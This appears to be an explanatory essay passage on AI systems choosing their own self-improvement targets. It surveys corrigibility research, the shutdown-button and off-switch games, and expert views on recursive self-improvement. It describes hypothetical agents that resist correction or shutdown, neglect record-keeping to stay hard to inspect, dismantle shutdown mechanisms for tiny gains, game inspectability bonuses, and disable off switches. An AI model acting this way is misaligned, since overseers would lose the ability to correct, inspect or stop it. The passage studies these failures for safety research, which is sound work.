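| Realistic | 1 | 6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the goal it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but doesn't realise that modifying itself will change how it acts, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in the situations its own actions lead to.

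The proof assumes that the agent can predict how each rewrite will change its behaviour. Current systems can't, which is why they test their changes. The proof also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's goal, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report a win.

Choosing an improvement target amounts to choosing the next policy, so in the abstract the theorem covers it. But it gives little reassurance about the two deficits. If the original utility function leaves out inspection, a realistic agent will fix the handling of several orders if that brings any gain. Everitt and colleagues also note that if the designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. Better records would make correction more likely, so by extension such an agent would have a reason to avoid improving them.

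Keeping a goal can cause another problem for a planner. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. A planner that did this would no longer test whether it can fix neglected deficits.

### Accepting correction

Another line of theory asks how to build a system that lets people correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

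- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

The last requirement bears on the choice of targets. Soares and colleagues studied it in a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have one utility function for the agent's task, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down properly, U_S. If being shut down is worth less to the agent than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

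They tried to make the agent indifferent by adding a compensating payment, f. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed]

The added reward makes the two cases equal in expected value. Such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but the added reward also removes any reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. The table shows an agent that can either make a tiny improvement at its task or keep its ability to shut down.

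| What the agent does | Task value | Shutdown value | Payment f | Total if someone presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves at its task | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |
| Keeps its shutdown behaviour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent chooses the improvement because it is fully compensated for the loss of 100. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the gain or how large the loss, including when it rewrites its own code. The two-deficits example has the same structure if better records matter only when people need to correct the agent.

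This result concerns one design for an agent that maximises expected utility, so it doesn't show that every planner would choose this way. But none of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. They also argue against simply adding penalties for bad behaviour, because the agent would still have a reason to look for harmful acts that the penalties don't cover. A planner with a bonus for "inspectability" might likewise game that signal by producing long, neat records that explain nothing.

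They leave open how much time and effort an agent should devote to keeping people able to shut it down. Someone has to set a limit, because without one the agent might use up its resources checking the shutdown mechanism again and again.

A later definition of corrigibility, from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), puts more weight on influence. Under it, a corrigible system follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A planner that obeys every decision could still fail that standard if it slants the diagnoses people use to make those decisions.

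### A reason to ask first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found conditions under which a system has its own reason to defer to people. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it is unsure what U is. If π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the advantage of asking is

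Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person approves the robot's action only when it helps her, so asking her first never makes things worse. If the robot thinks the action might either help or harm her, asking is strictly better than not asking.

Suppose a good target is worth 10 and a bad one −10. The planner assigns probability p to its top-ranked target being good, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting alone is worth 10(2p − 1) on average, while asking the reviewer is worth 10(p − e).

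| Planner's confidence in the target | Acting alone | Asking a perfect reviewer | Asking is better if the reviewer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

With these stakes, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the planner expects to be wrong itself. The reason to ask therefore weakens as the planner becomes more confident or the reviewer becomes overloaded. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not give an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

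Designers can't solve this by making the planner as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A planner with a long list of deficits has many actions to choose from.

The game covers whether the planner should ask before pursuing a target it has already picked, but not which targets it proposes. It also consists of a single decision in which the person is the only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that with other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A self-improving system has other sources, such as logs and test results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the person in the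 game knows the value of the action, but a reviewer may not know whether a target is worth pursuing.

Extending the game over many rounds leads to a different answer to the problem of the two deficits. At 70% confidence, asking a reviewer who errs 20% of the time is worth 5 per decision, or 6 if better records halve her error rate. So, unlike the indifferent agent, a planner that wants to serve people and treats their judgment as information has a reason to fix the records.

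Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about goals is enough to make a system safe. Suppose the designers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it find out what produces that. The system might learn whether stimulants or opiates work better, then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the details, but the mistake is in the instructions for resolving that uncertainty, which the system treats as correct.

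### The case for letting the system choose

*Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that lasting self-improvement requires agents to take over some of the choice of what to improve. It defines "metacognitive learning" as assessing what an agent can do, planning what and how it should learn, and evaluating how well the plan worked. The process is extrinsic if a fixed, human-designed mechanism controls it and intrinsic if the agent does.

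Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed mechanisms to fail when the task or the agent changes. A loop that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers works for mathematics, but it can't teach fine motor skills without a redesign, so people have to step in at each new domain. The agent's needs also change as it improves, since simple corrections may help a beginner but do nothing for an expert. They cite a finding that fixed loops stop working once a model's ability to produce answers outpaces its ability to judge them.

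Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*. It keeps a library of skills written as code and picks its next task based on what it can already do and what it might learn. It did better than versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts. More generally, they report that agents' own notions of curiosity and learnability often beat formulas written by people, which can misstate what is worth learning.

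Having people choose the targets is also far from perfect. People overlook defects, run out of time, and have preferences of their own. In RSI-Env, the worst result came from a target that people had chosen. A manager whose bonus depends on test scores would also put off the better records.

This comparison weakens much of the case against self-choice, because the first three premises apply to human planners too. Managers gain from a stronger product, have to fill the same gaps in the signals, and affect later checks by the order they choose. The fourth premise is different, because a system that picks its own target may change the part of itself that will make the next choice, while a manager remains the same person after picking one.

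The case for self-choice also has weaknesses. Progress in *Minecraft* is easy to count, and nobody suffers if an agent practises the wrong skill. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies. They also acknowledge that language models are often wrong about their own abilities. A model that judges answers less well than it produces them may be no better at judging what it most needs to learn.

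Liu and van der Schaar don't propose full autonomy. They warn that an agent left to itself could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, and that people who control everything become a bottleneck. They suggest three ways to share the work:

- People and agents oversee learning together, each doing what they do best.
- People set the high-level aims and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.
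- People hand over gradually, as the agent becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent.

The second arrangement suits the two-deficits problem. People could reserve every fourth round for making the system easier to inspect and let it choose freely in the other three. The system would then never have to choose between improving its records and raising its scores.

The gradual handover is riskier because it depends on the agent becoming more transparent, and a planner that always postpones better record-keeping would prevent that. Liu and van der Schaar disagree with the third premise of the argument against self-choice. They think oversight can grow along with the agent, provided that people keep updating the agent's limits and can trace its decisions about learning.

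### Three positions in between

Ball, an OpenAI employee who publishes his own views in Hyperdimensional, wrote in November 2026 that people should control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact". He would support laws to enforce this worldwide. But he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself.

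Ball sees ample evidence of the weak kind at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covers well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often do the specifying, working towards aims that managers set. He therefore opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, though he favours outside evaluators in the largest companies, public reports of incidents, and audits.

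So Ball disagrees with the argument's fourth premise. He accepts that a system directing its own succession would be dangerous, but he doesn't think the changed system makes the next choice today. His distinction is hardest to apply when a model writes the list of targets and a busy person approves the first item. This would be a problem by Ball's own standard of control "in actual fact", even though the person keeps the formal authority.

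Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raises a different worry in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026). If each AI creates a better one, someone has to define "better", and people might ask each new AI to refine the definition. Zittrain says this shows how different the AIs could be after a few generations, and how hard it is to start such a process.

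This version of the fourth premise doesn't require any bias. If each generation kept 95% of what remained of the original definition, about 60% would survive ten generations and about 36% would survive twenty. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem would refuse such revisions because it judges every change by its first goal. A system instructed to revise its goal is a different kind of agent, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

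Zittrain also questions the reply that people can reject or reverse a bad change. He thinks people might have ways to reverse course but might not want to use them if the systems were bringing great benefits. A company could face a small version of this problem if its most popular release were also the hardest to inspect.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people understand the situation well enough to set conditions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he describes a working group that met in October to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed so widely because the participants had different futures in mind. He distinguishes three, for the case where RSI takes off:

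- AI becomes much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems, but stays mostly within the digital world.
- AI acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms that people can follow.
- AI understands the world in a way that people can't follow at all.

Better records would help reviewers in the first two cases. In the third, reviewers might be unable to understand even complete and accurate records. Conitzer fears that people would then let the process continue because the AI argued that it was safe. He notes that judges may already hesitate to go against a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk.

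Conitzer therefore takes the third premise further than the others. Liu and van der Schaar want oversight to keep up with the agent, and Ball wants the law to guarantee practical control, but Conitzer isn't sure that human approval can stay meaningful. He also doesn't think people can hand the problem to an AI that researches alignment. If they automated that research completely, building the AI researcher would be their last alignment work, and they would have to get it right.

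He also asks why anyone would start a process they consider dangerous. In his simplest model, two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. The outcome depends on whether two processes are twice as dangerous as one.

| Expected damage | If the risks add up | If two processes are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
| r below ½ | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
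| r between ½ and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| r above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle row of the first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by starting, no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither start than that both do. In the last row of the second column, starting makes sense only for a player who expects the other to start too. A company deciding whether to let its system choose targets could face the same choice if doing so speeds up research and the danger spreads to everyone.

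Conitzer thinks two companies might both end up starting simply because each is used to expecting the other to push ahead. Since each would prefer that neither started, he believes they should be able to agree on that safer course.
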